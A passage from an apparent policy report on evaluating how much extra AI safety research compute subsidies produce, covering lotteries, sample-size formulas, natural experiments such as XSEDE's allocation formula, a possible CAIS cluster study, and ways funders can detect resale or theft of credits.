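The earlier example of 100,000 GPU-hours can be run as a lottery. Suppose 50 labs each win 2,000 hours and 50 similar labs lose the draw. After a year, the evaluator averages the hours that each group used for safety research:

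| Source of compute | Winners | Losers | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The award | 1,740 | 0 | +1,740 |
| Bought by the lab | 400 | 1,000 | −600 |
| Free from elsewhere | 100 | 300 | −200 |
| Total | 2,240 | 1,300 | +940 |

The additionality rate is again 47%, but the evaluator could calculate the displaced hours from the difference between the groups, without asking anyone what they would have done. The remaining 260 hours of each award went unused or to other work. If winners reported the 160 hours diverted to other work as safety research, the measured rate would rise to 55%, so evaluators still need to check for diversion when a lottery is used.

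Compute funders usually want to know what their programme adds to the compute researchers can already get. If lottery losers buy GPUs or get them from another donor, those hours are part of the counterfactual that the trial is meant to measure. An evaluator who excluded these losers would be comparing the winners with labs that had no alternative, and would overstate additionality. This differs from a drug trial, where control patients who get the drug elsewhere are a problem because doctors want to know what the drug itself does.

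The exception is compute that losers get only because they took part. Bakhshi and colleagues warn of "substitution bias" if a firm finds other public support through applying to the scheme or taking part in its evaluation. Cornet and colleagues note that applying may alert firms to research services they had not considered. In a compute trial, a lab might use its unsuccessful proposal to win credits from another company. Asking losers when and how they found their other compute would help identify these cases. Stafford and colleagues recommend deciding before a trial how to treat applicants who find other funding. For additionality, the sensible rule is to count the compute losers get elsewhere and report separately any that came from taking part.

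### Unused awards, dropout and sharing

Evaluators should compare everyone who won with everyone who lost, even if some winners never used their award. Statisticians call this intention-to-treat analysis. It matters because many winners may not use their award. In a later British voucher lottery, only 66.5% of winning firms redeemed their vouchers, according to *The effectiveness of public support for high-potential businesses*, the register entry for a follow-up study. Firms that redeem a voucher are probably better organised or keener than those that do not, and evaluators cannot identify their equivalents among the losers.

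Suppose winners use 940 more hours than losers on average, but a fifth of the winners never log in. If an unused award has no effect, the labs that used their awards gained an average of 1,175 hours (940 ÷ 0.8). That figure is useful for planning, but the additionality rate should be based on 940, because the programme awarded hours to all the winners.

A separate problem is that losers are more likely than winners to drop out of the follow-up. In the Dutch study, 71% of winners and 48% of the losers approached gave usable interviews. In Manchester, 78% of the winners in the first survey were still responding a year after the projects ended, compared with 52% of the losers, even though the evaluators paid firms to answer. Bakhshi and colleagues found no systematic differences between firms that stayed and firms that left, but they could check only the characteristics they had recorded.

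In the compute example, suppose 30 of the 50 losers reply and report an average of 1,600 hours, while the silent 20 averaged 850 because some had given up their projects. The true average is 1,300, but the evaluator uses 1,600 and calculates an additionality rate of 32% instead of 47%. If the silent labs had instead been heavy users, the rate would be too high. Cluster logs and bills can fill some of these gaps. For the rest, the evaluator can recalculate the rate with high and low guesses for the missing labs' hours.

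Sharing compute distorts the comparison between winners and losers even if everyone replies. If each winner lets a losing lab use 200 of its hours, the winners' average falls to 2,040 and the losers' rises to 1,500. The gap shrinks by twice the number of hours shared, from 940 to 540, although the programme has added just as much safety research as before. Sharing is most likely between people who already work together, so the programme should enter labs rather than individuals in the draw, and treat labs with a joint project as a single entry. The Dutch scheme made its vouchers non-transferable, though winners could combine up to ten of them on one research question.

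### Lotteries for research grants

Most research funders that use lotteries adopted them to make decisions fairer or to reduce reviewers' work, not to measure what their grants add. Nature's *When the best decision is no decision* (2026) reports a new wave of funders using lotteries to break ties. Lotteries are not limited to small grants. According to The Scientist's *Q&A*, the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark planned to use a partial lottery for grants of $500,000 and $800,000.

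The British Academy began drawing lots for grants of up to £10,000 in 2022 and has extended the trial to 2028. *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (British Academy, 2025) reports that applications rose by about 70% and that about 60% of applicants in each round pass the quality threshold. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%. These increases are before-and-after comparisons, so other trends may have contributed, but they suggest that a lottery can change who applies. If a compute lottery attracted more researchers with no other access to GPUs, displacement measured under the lottery would be lower than the displacement the programme caused before.

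New Zealand's Health Research Council has drawn lots among shortlisted applicants since 2013. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) used these lotteries to compare the later output of 88 winners and losers. Over an average of 3.8 years, winners published at 0.95 times the losers' rate. The 95% interval of 0.67 to 1.39 is consistent with anything from a one-third fall in publications to a 39% rise. The result for citations was similarly imprecise. With so few researchers, publications vary too much to reveal a modest effect. GPU-hours are a better main outcome for a compute trial because the award affects them directly and within months.

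### How many applicants a trial needs

The usual standard is 80% power at 5% significance. If the effect is real and as large as expected, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting it, and if there is no effect, it has a 5% chance of finding one by mistake. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as completing a project, the number needed in each group is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

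Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of losers and winners who complete their projects, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance. For an outcome such as spending, with standard deviation σ (a measure of how much labs vary) and an expected difference d, the formula is:

n = 15.7 × σ² ÷ d²

Spending records from before the draw reduce the number of labs the evaluator needs, because much of the variation between labs existed before the draw. If earlier and later spending have a correlation of r, the evaluator can multiply the required sample size, n, by 1 − r². A correlation of 0.8 cuts the sample by 64%.

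| Effect to detect | Needed per group |
|---|---:|
| Projects completed rise from 40% to 60% | 95 |
| Projects completed rise from 40% to 50% | 385 |
| Spending changes by $10,000 (standard deviation $40,000) | 250 |
| The same, with baseline spending correlated at 0.8 | 90 |

These numbers count only labs with usable data, so if only 70% respond, a trial that needs 90 labs per group has to start with about 130 per group. An effect as large as the Dutch one, from 8% to 87%, would be detectable with a dozen firms in each group. Effects in compute trials will usually be smaller, because many labs that lose the lottery will run a reduced version of their project.

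AISI's Alignment Project made just over 60 awards in its first round. If it had drawn 60 winners by lot and followed 60 losers, the smallest effects it could have reliably detected would have been a rise in completed projects from 40% to about 65%, or a change in spending of about $20,500. Good baseline records would have reduced the detectable change in spending to about $12,300. Both spending figures are optimistic because they assume a standard deviation of $40,000. The largest grants were twenty times the smallest, so spending would probably vary far more than that. Drawing lots separately for small and large projects would help, as would measuring spending relative to the size of the request.

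Following more losers also helps, and it requires no extra compute. A trial with 60 winners and 180 losers has the same power as one with 90 of each, which is enough to detect the $10,000 change if baseline records are good. But it would need 240 suitable applicants. The British Academy's latest round had 244 awards and over 1,200 applications, but few safety programmes are likely to approach that size.

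Several small programmes could pool their results instead. Five programmes that each drew 20 winners and 20 losers would have 100 labs in each group. Each programme should run its own draw, and the evaluator should compare winners with losers within each programme before averaging. Otherwise, if one programme accepts most of its well-funded applicants and another accepts few of its poorly funded ones, the combined winners will be better funded than the combined losers. A single programme can pool successive rounds in the same way.

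Pooling results across programmes works only if they measure the same outcomes. Stafford (2025), in *ARMA Research Evaluation SIG Drop-In Session*, describes work on a common set of outcomes for experiments by research funders, along with a catalogue of partial lotteries. Candidate outcomes include application volume, project quality and diversity. Compute programmes would also have to measure GPU-hours by source, converted to one type of GPU. They would have to share lists of winners so that a lab that loses one draw but wins another is not counted as unsubsidised.

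### Objections

An oversubscribed programme has to refuse some good proposals, and when reviewers can't separate them, the choice may depend on who happened to read which one. Some applicants will still think it unfair to lose by chance after writing a good proposal, though Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that rejected applicants have been more accepting of the outcome since the British Academy began drawing lots. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* points out that a pure lottery leaves losers without feedback. A programme that reviews proposals before the draw can still pass on the reviewers' comments.

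A lottery that ignores need may give compute to a well-funded lab and none to a student with no other access to GPUs. Giving applicants with less compute better odds would make this less common but wouldn't eliminate it. The programme would also have to check claims of need against baseline records.

Urgent work, such as safety tests before a model's release, should not wait for a draw, so a programme can set aside some compute for it. The programme should define "urgent" in advance and log each exception before the draw, or staff may use the exemption to let applicants they favour skip the lottery.

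The remaining objection is that a lottery wastes expert judgement. Anete Vingre of the consultancy Technopolis, which evaluated a partial lottery at the Austrian Science Fund, replies that experts still decide which proposals are good enough, and the lottery replaces only the fine ranking among those. In *Funding high-risk research*, Vingre reports that the lottery weakened the link between funding and applicants' earlier citations, and that citations of the funded work varied more than under the fund's conventional grants. The scheme also sought out risky ideas, which may explain some of the extra variation.

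A compute programme can test whether experts can rank the middle group. Reviewers score every proposal before the draw, and the evaluator later checks whether high-scoring winners produced better research, or added more compute, than low-scoring ones. If they did, the lottery provides evidence but funds worse projects than reviewers would have chosen, so the programme should fund more applicants directly and draw lots among fewer. It then has to rely more on other comparisons, such as one between applicants just above and just below a score cut-off.

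## Comparison groups without a lottery

Programmes that don't award compute by lottery still create comparison groups by accident. Reviewers might fund a proposal that scored 71 and reject a very similar one that scored 69, or a lab might get only 60% of the hours it needs because it applied in a busy quarter. Economists call these natural experiments. Studying them costs less than running a trial because the awards have already been made, but evaluators have to argue that the two groups were alike, since they weren't chosen at random.

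### Just above and just below the line

Suppose a compute programme scores proposals out of 100 and funds those that reach 70. Labs that score 95 probably have better staff and more money than labs that score 45. But the difference between a 69 and a 71 may be due to who read the proposal. If labs just above the cut-off go on to use many more GPU-hours for safety research than labs just below it, the award is the most likely reason. In a regression discontinuity design, evaluators fit one trend to the labs below the cut-off and another to those above it, then measure the gap between the two trends at 70.

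Awards rarely follow scores exactly, because staff reject some high scorers and fund some low ones. Evaluators can account for this with a "fuzzy" regression discontinuity, which divides the jump in the outcome at the cutoff by the jump in the chance of an award. Suppose each award is 2,000 GPU-hours, and the share of applicants who get one rises from 10% just below the cutoff to 90% just above it. If safety GPU-hours jump by 600 per applicant at the cutoff, each award added an average of 600 ÷ 0.8 = 750 hours. The additionality rate is 750 ÷ 2,000, or 37.5%.

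The key assumption is that nothing else relevant changes abruptly at the cut-off of 70. Reviewers who know the cut-off can break that assumption by raising a favourite's score from 69 to 70, so evaluators should look for unusually many scores just above it and unusually few just below. They should also check that labs' earlier spending on compute doesn't jump at 70, since an award cannot change what a lab spent before it applied. Another check is to repeat the calculation at 60 and 80, where the estimated effect should be close to zero because the chance of an award doesn't jump.

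The estimate applies only to labs that scored near the cutoff. It is useful to a funder considering lowering the cutoff from 70 to 65, but it provides little evidence about the top-scoring labs, which may have the most money of their own.

Some programmes have no usable cut-off score. Many US federal agencies let their staff choose among applications after peer review, and *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, which examined a training award for young health researchers, concludes that regression discontinuity does not fit many science-funding schemes. A compute programme that admits people one at a time without scoring them can't use the method at all. Even with a cut-off, a fund with 60 awards might have only 20 or 30 applicants close to it, which is too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

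### Research grants in the United States and Norway

The best-known cut-off study of research funding, Jacob and Lefgren's *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (2011), found a small effect. It covered every application for the NIH's standard research grant from 1980 to 2000, funded or not. The score needed to win a grant varied, which helped to separate the effect of the money from the quality of the proposal. A grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to about one more publication over the next five years, a rise of 7%, so winners would have published about 14 papers without it. A conventional comparison of winners and losers gave much the same result.

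Jacob and Lefgren attribute the small effect to displacement, since scientists who miss an NIH grant can compete for other funding. The 7% figure is consistent with this but does not prove it, because the effect would be just as small if unsuccessful applicants found no other funding and an extra $1.7 million produced few papers. A compute programme could distinguish these explanations by recording the GPU-hours that unsuccessful applicants obtain elsewhere.

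*The Impact of Research Grants on Publications and Patents Across Disciplines* (Adda, Oliboni and Ottaviani, 2023) used the same design in Norway, where one public funder dominates every discipline and researchers have relatively few alternatives. It analysed 13,474 applications from 6,665 researchers. A grant added 5.1 articles in the second to fourth years after the application. Unfunded applicants averaged 9.1 articles, so this is an increase of 57%, about eight times the American figure.

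The Norwegian estimate has some weaknesses. The data did not fully identify the panel that judged each application, so Adda and colleagues had to infer the cut-offs from the grades of funded proposals in each programme and year. The estimate is also larger than the simple difference between funded and unfunded applicants, which was only 3.0 articles. Funders usually pick stronger researchers, so the simple difference would normally overstate the grant's effect. Researchers near the cut-off may have gained more than average, or the estimate of 5.1 may be too high.

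Adda and colleagues also note Jacob and Lefgren's warning that their own estimate understates the effect of funding, because unsuccessful applicants may have had other grants that the data did not show. But the smaller estimate is the relevant one for additionality, because the counterfactual should include replacement grants, just as it includes the compute that lottery losers find elsewhere.

### When a formula cuts the award

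A programme can also create a comparison by giving everyone less than they need. Boudou and McKeon studied XSEDE, the US supercomputer network, which had more demand than capacity for most of 2015 to 2022. Each quarter it shared out computing time in four steps:

1. Researchers requested hours and supported the request with test runs.
2. Reviewers recommended the number of hours each project needed, without knowing how much capacity XSEDE had or how much others had asked for.
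3. Staff moved some projects from overbooked machines to similar ones with room.
4. If demand still exceeded supply, staff applied a formula that cut the recommendations.

The formula, slightly rearranged, is:

award = (1 − G) × (N + F × O) × S

N is the part of the recommendation backed by NSF grants. O is the rest, which XSEDE gave lower priority through the factor F. S cuts large recommendations by more than small ones. Staff solved for G each quarter so that the awards fitted the supply.

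Suppose a project is recommended for 100,000 hours, half of them backed by NSF, and that F is 0.8 and S is 1. The project gets 81,000 hours in a quiet quarter with G at 0.1, and 54,000 in a busy quarter with G at 0.4. The 27,000-hour difference depends on how much time other projects needed, not on this project's merits.

Boudou and McKeon compared projects by the share of their recommended hours they received. They held constant the size of the recommendation, the NSF share, the field and the year the project began. The key assumption is that how crowded the machines were was unrelated to how productive a project would have been.

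They tested this and found no significant relationship between the share received and the lead researcher's seniority, type of university, earlier papers or earlier citations. The share was also unrelated to how far a request exceeded the recommendation, so researchers who asked for too much do not seem to have distorted the comparison. These are good signs, but the tests cover only the characteristics that the programme recorded.

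### How large was the effect?

The sample began with 1,063 projects, of which 711 had at least one identifiable paper and usable records. On average, those 711 projects received about 90% of their recommended hours and produced 6.4 papers. Boudou and McKeon's headline result is that 10% more compute goes with 15% more papers. Elsewhere in their October 2024 draft, they say the 15% goes with a rise of ten percentage points in the share of recommended hours received, which is a different quantity.

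Their regression tables imply smaller effects in both cases. The main regression uses the logarithm of the number of papers, and its coefficient on the share received is 0.902. An increase of ten percentage points in that share therefore implies 9.4% more papers (e^0.0902 ≈ 1.094). In an alternative version that also uses the logarithm of compute, the coefficient is 0.611, so 10% more hours go with about 6% more papers.

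| Change in compute | Increase in papers given in the text | Increase implied by the tables | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 percentage points more of the recommended hours | 15% | 9% | 4–15% |
| 10% more hours | 15% | 6% | 2–10% |
| From 59% to 100% of the recommended hours | 60% | 45% | 18–78% |

The lower figures are also easier to believe. If 10% more compute produced 15% more papers, output would grow faster than compute even with staff and everything else unchanged. A project with six papers would gain about half a paper from ten percentage points more compute. Boudou (2026), a CV dated June, lists the study as under revision for *Organization Science*, so the published version may settle the discrepancy.

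Even these figures could be biased, because Boudou and McKeon combined each project's first award with all its renewals, and some projects lasted longer than others. After new machines opened in 2021, XSEDE had nearly enough capacity for everyone. A project that started in 2018 and kept renewing until 2022 would therefore tend to have a higher overall share than one that stopped in 2020, and would also have had two more years in which to publish. Controlling for total recommended hours removes some of this bias, but perhaps not all. Boudou and McKeon point to a bias in the opposite direction, since productive projects may get larger recommendations when they renew, and the formula cuts large recommendations more.

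More compute also changed what people studied. Boudou and McKeon used software to extract topics from paper abstracts, and counted how often other XSEDE researchers used each topic. Based on the figures in their tables, ten percentage points more compute was associated with topics that others used about 6% less, or about 16% less in each project's least conventional paper. Papers also covered about 4% more topics on average.

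The evidence for newer topics is weaker. The average age of a project's topics did not change significantly. In each project's paper with the newest topics, those topics were about five months more recent for every ten percentage points, although the figure in the study's text is four years, and the result was only marginally significant. Journal quality and average citations did not change, but each project's least-cited paper received about 6% fewer citations. Boudou and McKeon suggest that unusual topics attract less follow-up work. A safety funder might welcome this kind of behavioural additionality, since a lab with spare hours may try a question that nobody else is working on, but unpopular topics are not always neglected ones.

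### Papers that would have appeared anyway

Even a correct estimate of extra papers would not be an additionality rate. Boudou and McKeon have no data on the computing that researchers bought or borrowed elsewhere. They argue that there was little of it, citing interviews, proposals and the nature of large simulations. In one proposal, an astronomer said he needed more hours than his university could provide. That may well be true, but applicants had an incentive to say so.

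This gap is more serious because they counted a paper only if it acknowledged XSEDE or its author had reported it to XSEDE. Suppose a researcher would write the same six papers with a full or a reduced award. With the full award, she does the computing for all six on XSEDE and credits it in each. With the reduced award, she does the computing for one of them on her university's cluster and credits XSEDE only in the other five. The study would record one extra paper for the full award, although her output was the same.

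Researchers who use rentable GPUs can make that switch more easily than XSEDE's users could. Materials research was the most common field in the sample, followed by biophysics and materials engineering. The two machines listed as GPU systems supplied under 6% of the computing done on the ten busiest machines. *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (2025) argues that cloud companies now design their machines and prices around AI, which leaves them poorly suited to other kinds of science. Safety researchers, by contrast, are among the customers those companies design for. If half of the extra hours replaced hours the lab would have rented, the 6% rise in papers would shrink to roughly 3%.

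XSEDE's procedure is still worth copying. A safety programme could ask reviewers how many hours each project needs before telling them how many are available, cut the recommendations by a fixed formula, and record both numbers. The evaluator would then compare the labs' total safety GPU-hours from all sources. Suppose labs with a recommended 4,000 hours get 3,600 in a quiet quarter and 2,400 in a busy one, and use all of them on approved work. If the labs in the busy quarter buy 500 more hours than the others and get 200 more free from other sources, their total is only 500 hours lower. The extra 1,200 hours awarded in the quiet quarter therefore added 500, an additionality rate of 42%. As with a comparison between larger and smaller awards in a lottery, this rate applies to the last hours awarded, not the whole award.

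The release of a popular new model may fill a subsidised cluster and push up rental prices in the same month, a complication that XSEDE's users mostly did not face. Labs with reduced awards would then replace fewer of the missing hours than usual, and the evaluator's estimate of additionality would be too high for normal times. Recording the market price each quarter would at least reveal the problem.

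### Before and after access

When a programme opens or closes to some labs but not others, evaluators can compare how the two groups change. This is a difference-in-differences design. Suppose some labs lose access to a free cluster on which each had been using 2,500 GPU-hours a year for safety research, while similar labs keep their access and go on using the same number of free hours:

| Average safety GPU-hours per lab, all sources | Year before | Year after | Change |
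|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Labs that lose access | 3,000 | 1,400 | −1,600 |
| Labs that keep access | 3,000 | 3,300 | +300 |

A simple before-and-after comparison suggests that labs that lost 2,500 hours of free compute did 1,600 fewer hours of safety research, an additionality rate of 64%. But labs generally used more compute by the second year. If the labs that lost access would also have increased their use by 300 hours, the real loss was 1,900 hours, and the rate was 76%.

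The key assumption is that both groups would have followed parallel trends if access had not changed. Evaluators can't observe this, but they can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years. They can also rerun the analysis as if access had ended a year earlier. If the analysis shows an effect at that false date, the groups were already diverging.

Advance notice can bias the comparison. Labs that learn in spring that they will lose access to the cluster in autumn may rush their experiments, which raises the "before" figure and exaggerates the later fall. Losing access also does not simply reverse the effects of gaining it. A lab keeps the code and skills it acquired, which may make it more willing to rent GPUs, but it may have let its place on a university cluster lapse and need months to get it back. Evaluators should therefore follow labs for more than one year and report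 the effects of gaining and losing access separately.

The timing of the change also has to be unrelated to demand. ACCESS (2025), XSEDE's successor, now lets machine operators offer temporary discounts, partly to attract users to underused machines. If use of a machine rises after a discount, some of the rise may be a recovery that would have happened anyway, and some may come from users who left other machines. Still, researchers who exchange their allocation during a discount keep the better rate for the rest of the project, so two similar groups that exchanged a week apart could end up with quite different amounts of compute. Boudou, McKeon and Kyle Myers are studying a marketplace for supercomputing access.

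### The first university computers

The longest before-and-after study of research computing is Aldighieri and Malpassi's *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science* (2026), which traced 2,200 computers installed at 184 US universities and linked them to the universities' publications. These universities opened their computing centres between 1951 and 1969, and similar institutions often did so years apart because they relied on gifts and one-off grants. New York University got a UNIVAC I in 1952 through a joint venture with the Atomic Energy Commission, while the University of Chicago got the same model in 1958 as a donation from the manufacturer.

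Researchers had to use the computer at their own university or go without. Several western universities could send work to a centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, but outside institutions had less than an hour a day to transmit data, and their staff had to travel there to fix program errors. There was almost no rental market to distort the comparison.

Universities that acquired computers early may have been growing faster in other ways too. Aldighieri and Malpassi therefore added a comparison between subjects, making the design a triple difference. They measured how much each subject had relied on manual or mechanical calculation in papers from 1940 to 1944, before digital computers existed. They then compared the gap between calculation-heavy and other subjects at universities that had a computer with the same gap at universities still waiting for one.

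In the physical sciences, calculation-heavy subjects produced about 15% more papers than the others ten years after installation, and each paper received about 22% more citations. In the social sciences the figures were 10% and 32%. Research also shifted towards simulation and new methods, and away from empirical work. Aldighieri and Malpassi conclude that scientists already knew which problems they wanted to solve and lacked only the means to do the calculations.

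Their separate before-and-after estimates for whole subjects are larger. Publications rose by about 31% in subjects near the top of the range for how much calculation they need, and by about 17% in those near the bottom. Computers may have helped the second group too, or growing universities may have hired more people in every department. The comparison between subjects removes growth that affects a whole university, but it can be distorted when researchers switch topics. If a physicist gives up a topic that needs little calculation for one that needs a lot, the gap between the subjects widens from both sides while total research stays the same.

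Evaluators of AI safety programmes could also use a triple difference, because some safety research involves retraining large models and some is mostly mathematics. If a lab's mathematical papers increase as much after a compute award as its papers on retrained models, a new grant or colleague is a better explanation than the GPUs. If only the compute-heavy work grows, the evaluator should check whether researchers left mathematical projects to do it.

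Wang, Quang Huynh and Tang (2026) used difference-in-differences to study more recent university computing platforms in *Powering Innovation*. Universities with a platform improved significantly on a measure of "innovation efficiency", though the gains varied by region and type of university. The result can't be converted into an additionality rate because it measures efficiency rather than GPU-hours or papers. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to universities attracting and training leading researchers. If a professor moves to a university for its new cluster, the gain there is matched by a loss at her old university. A safety programme could produce the same pattern if subsidised labs hired researchers away from unsubsidised ones.

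### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ most obviously in what researchers could do without the support:

| Study | Support | Effect | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob and Lefgren | NIH grant of about $1.7 million | 7% more publications over five years | Many funders |
| Adda and colleagues | Norwegian research grant | 57% more articles in years two to four | Few funders |
| Boudou and McKeon | Ten percentage points more of the needed compute | About 9% more papers | Few, judging by interviews and proposals |
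| Aldighieri and Malpassi | First computer on campus | 15% more papers in calculation-heavy physical sciences, relative to other subjects | Almost none |

The two grant studies are the easiest to compare because they share a design, and the effect was much larger where researchers had fewer other sources of funding. Adda and colleagues also cite Ganguli's cut-off study of emergency grants to more than 28,000 Soviet scientists after the Soviet Union collapsed. Those scientists presumably had hardly any other funding, and the grants more than doubled their publications and kept some of them in science.

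But alternatives can't be the whole explanation. In another study that Adda and colleagues cite, a Dutch technology funder's open grants had no detectable effect on publications, while its grants for chosen themes had a significant one, even though applicants to both worked in the same small country. The support and the effects measured also varied, so ranking the four percentages would mean very little. A grant can pay for staff, XSEDE gave only computing time, and the first computers made possible some calculations that no number of assistants could have finished. The 7% and the 57% are effects of a whole grant, while Boudou and McKeon estimated the effect of a slightly larger award to people who already had one.

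A compute programme could test the role of alternatives much more directly with its own applicants. It could use pre-award records to separate those who had a cluster or cloud budget from those who did not, and estimate the additionality rate for each group. If the rate were 30% for the first group and 80% for the second, the programme could plan its next round far better from these results than from a comparison between Norway and the United States.

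### A possible study of the CAIS cluster

The CAIS cluster may offer a natural experiment in safety research because its entry rules have changed. In one version of its application form, which carries a notice that applications are closed, CAIS invites anyone to apply but says the form is mainly for professors because capacity is limited. By 21 September 2025, CAIS had limited new outside applications to Schmidt Sciences grantees. The form is undated, so the month the Schmidt rule began would have to come from CAIS's records.

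It would be better to compare researchers without Schmidt grants whom CAIS admitted in the last months under the old rule with similar researchers whom it turned away in the first months under the new one than to compare Schmidt grantees with everyone else before and after the rule. The grant also brings money and staff, so the second comparison would mix its effect with that of the cluster. The first assumes that the kind of person who asked for access did not change in between. Evaluators can test this with the applicants' earlier publications and compute use, provided that CAIS kept the enquiries it turned down.

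A cut in the size of the cluster would allow a different comparison, but public descriptions show no such cut between early 2023 and late 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety (CAIS)* cites a copy of CAIS's page from 15 March 2023 that lists 256 GPUs, and the September 2025 page lists the same number. CAIS's technical documentation lists 32 machines with eight GPUs each, which gives the same total. Each GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the number 80 in a description of the cluster may refer to gigabytes rather than GPUs.

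If CAIS did cut the cluster from 256 GPUs to 80, it removed about 1.5 million GPU-hours a year, or 69% of capacity. Large experiments probably suffered most, because the queueing software favours small jobs. The evaluator could compare labs that had run large jobs with labs that had run small ones, before and after the cut, much as Aldighieri and Malpassi compared subjects. Staff can move urgent jobs up the queue, so the evaluator would need a record of those exceptions. People on training programmes and other early-career researchers can use only part of the cluster, so they should form a separate group.

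Either study would need data that only CAIS and the labs hold:

| Data | Source | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of each change in the entry rules and in the number of working GPUs | CAIS | Setting the "before" and "after" periods |
| Applications and enquiries, including refusals | CAIS | Finding a comparison group |
| GPUs, running time and waiting time for each job | Cluster logs | Free hours gained or lost |
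| Cloud bills and university cluster records for at least two years on each side | Labs | Displacement and earlier trends |
| Dates and amounts of Schmidt Sciences and other grants | Funders and labs | Separating the effect of money from the effect of compute |

Cluster logs alone can't show whether a lab that lost access abandoned its experiments or rented GPUs instead.

The small number of labs also limits what evaluators can detect. CAIS's page lists 16 professors among the researchers it supports. With 16 labs in each group, evaluators could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more, which would be about $40,000 if that were the standard deviation of the labs' spending. If CAIS changes the rules again, it could get better evidence at little cost by fixing the date of the change in advance, keeping a list of everyone it turns away and asking them for their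 cloud bills a year later.

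## Detecting resale of credits and accounts

Comparing recipients with other labs works only if the evaluator knows whose work the subsidised compute supported. A cloud bill looks the same whether a recipient spent 2,000 GPU-hours on her own experiments or sold them to a start-up. The provider, the university and the funder each hold part of the evidence that could reveal a resale, but they rarely compare it.

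### What a recipient can hand over

| Form of support | What could change hands | What the provider can record |
|---|---|---|
| Credit balance | The account that holds it | Spending by date and service |
| Personal login | The login | Time and place of each sign-in |
| Key to a company's models | The key | Requests, and the address that sent them |
| Rented machine | Access to the machine | Type of machine and running time |
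| Account on a shared cluster | The account, or jobs run through it | Sign-ins, GPUs and running time for each job |

A programme that runs its own cluster has the records in the last row, but one that hands out another company's credits gets only what the company or the recipient agrees to share.

API keys and rented machines can hide the final user even from the provider. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program send requests to a model without anyone signing in. If the requests pass through an intermediary with many customers, the provider sees only the intermediary, as Qian explains in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens*. The recipient of a rented machine decides who can connect to it, and the cloud company bills for the time but doesn't normally inspect the work.

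### Credits for sale

Start-ups have swapped spare credits for years, but brokers now buy and resell them as a business. In *Who Are the Token Brokers?*, Lenhard (2026) says he first heard of the trade from a friend who was receiving offers of Anthropic tokens at steep discounts. He wrote to several brokers, and one offered him $100,000 of model use a day. He also found public marketplaces that listed credits at 30% to 80% below the official price.

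Some sellers had received their credits free. One forum post offered about $2,500 of OpenAI credits that the seller had earned through Startup School, an event run by the start-up investor Y Combinator. Another offered $10,000 of OpenAI credits without giving their origin. Gupta had written in *Announcing the YC AI Stack* (January 2026) that students who attend Y Combinator's events would get over $20,000 in cloud credits and over $5,000 in model credits, and the $2,500 may have come from this package. Credits given for attending an event are hard to police because there is no approved project to compare the spending with.

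Lenhard roughly estimates that sellers were offering "tens of millions" of credits across the places he looked. He works for a security company with a commercial interest in the problem, and he counted offers rather than sales. He also listed $210,000 of credits to see how one marketplace worked, and the site had not approved the listing when he wrote. An advertisement is therefore weak evidence that the credits exist, and even weaker evidence that anyone bought them.

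None of the listings he shows mentions a safety research programme. The marketplace he tried asked sellers to choose a discount of 40% to 80%, so a $1,000 research credit would bring in $200 to $600 before any fee. The lab in the earlier example, with $100,000 in credits, would gain from selling some of them only if the price were above 50 cents on the dollar, which is near the top of that range. A researcher with no further use for leftover credits might accept much less.

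Qian describes a larger market in China, where Anthropic does not offer its models. Resellers charge as little as a tenth of the official price, and their supply includes other people's unused quota and accounts bought at education discounts. Qian relies on public discussions and informal conversations, so there is no reliable figure for how much of the supply was originally subsidised.

According to Caixin's *Widespread Abuse Found in China's Consumer Goods Subsidies* (2025), local government auditors found people improperly claiming millions of yuan from subsidies meant to boost consumer spending. The audits do not measure how often compute subsidies are misused, but they show the value of auditors who can demand records, whereas Lenhard could see only what sellers chose to advertise.

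### When someone steals the key

Criminals also sell stolen access, in which case the account holder is a victim. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that in cases Google's security teams investigated this year, thieves ran up more than $100,000 of charges in a day. In one case, a thief supplying a resale service made over 500,000 requests in less than eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. At that rate, a $1,000 research credit would last about half a minute. Google expects the illegal resale market to keep growing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*.

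Theft and resale can leave similar traces in the provider's records, including requests from unfamiliar places and a rapidly falling balance. The recipient's behaviour is more informative, because a researcher whose credits were stolen can't finish her study and so has good reason to report the theft, while one who sold them would want to avoid questions.

The provider can also cancel the key and issue a new one. If the strange requests stop for good, theft is the more likely explanation. If they resume under the new key, either the recipient is sharing it or a thief still has access to her account. The provider needs to secure the account before anyone accuses her.

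The account of hours awarded should list stolen hours separately from resold hours. The project loses both, but the remedy for theft is better security, and counting stolen hours as resold would make recipients look less honest than they are.

### Checking identity and affiliation

The first chance to prevent resale is when people apply. Fraudsters sometimes pose as the kind of user a programme wants to help. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its Claude models. It said fraudsters most often exploited the routes for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, and that it had tightened its checks on all three. These were false sign-ups, not genuine recipients selling their awards, but a safety programme with loose entry rules could attract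 the same people.

A university can confirm that an applicant works there, and the funder can check her name against other awards. Goel's *OpenAI to provide free ChatGPT access to researchers* reports that applicants to ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, which gives scientists free use of OpenAI's chatbot, have to verify their affiliation and describe their active projects. The programme is too big for much closer scrutiny. OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* announced 50,000 new awards for November 2026, given first come, first served.

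OpenAI's *Codex for Open Source Program Terms* let the company ask open-source maintainers who seek support for proof of identity and of control over their code. It can withdraw support from anyone who resells it or uses several identities to get more than one award. Checks for duplicate identities matter most when awards are small, because a researcher has little reason to risk her account for $600, but someone with a hundred false names could get $60,000.

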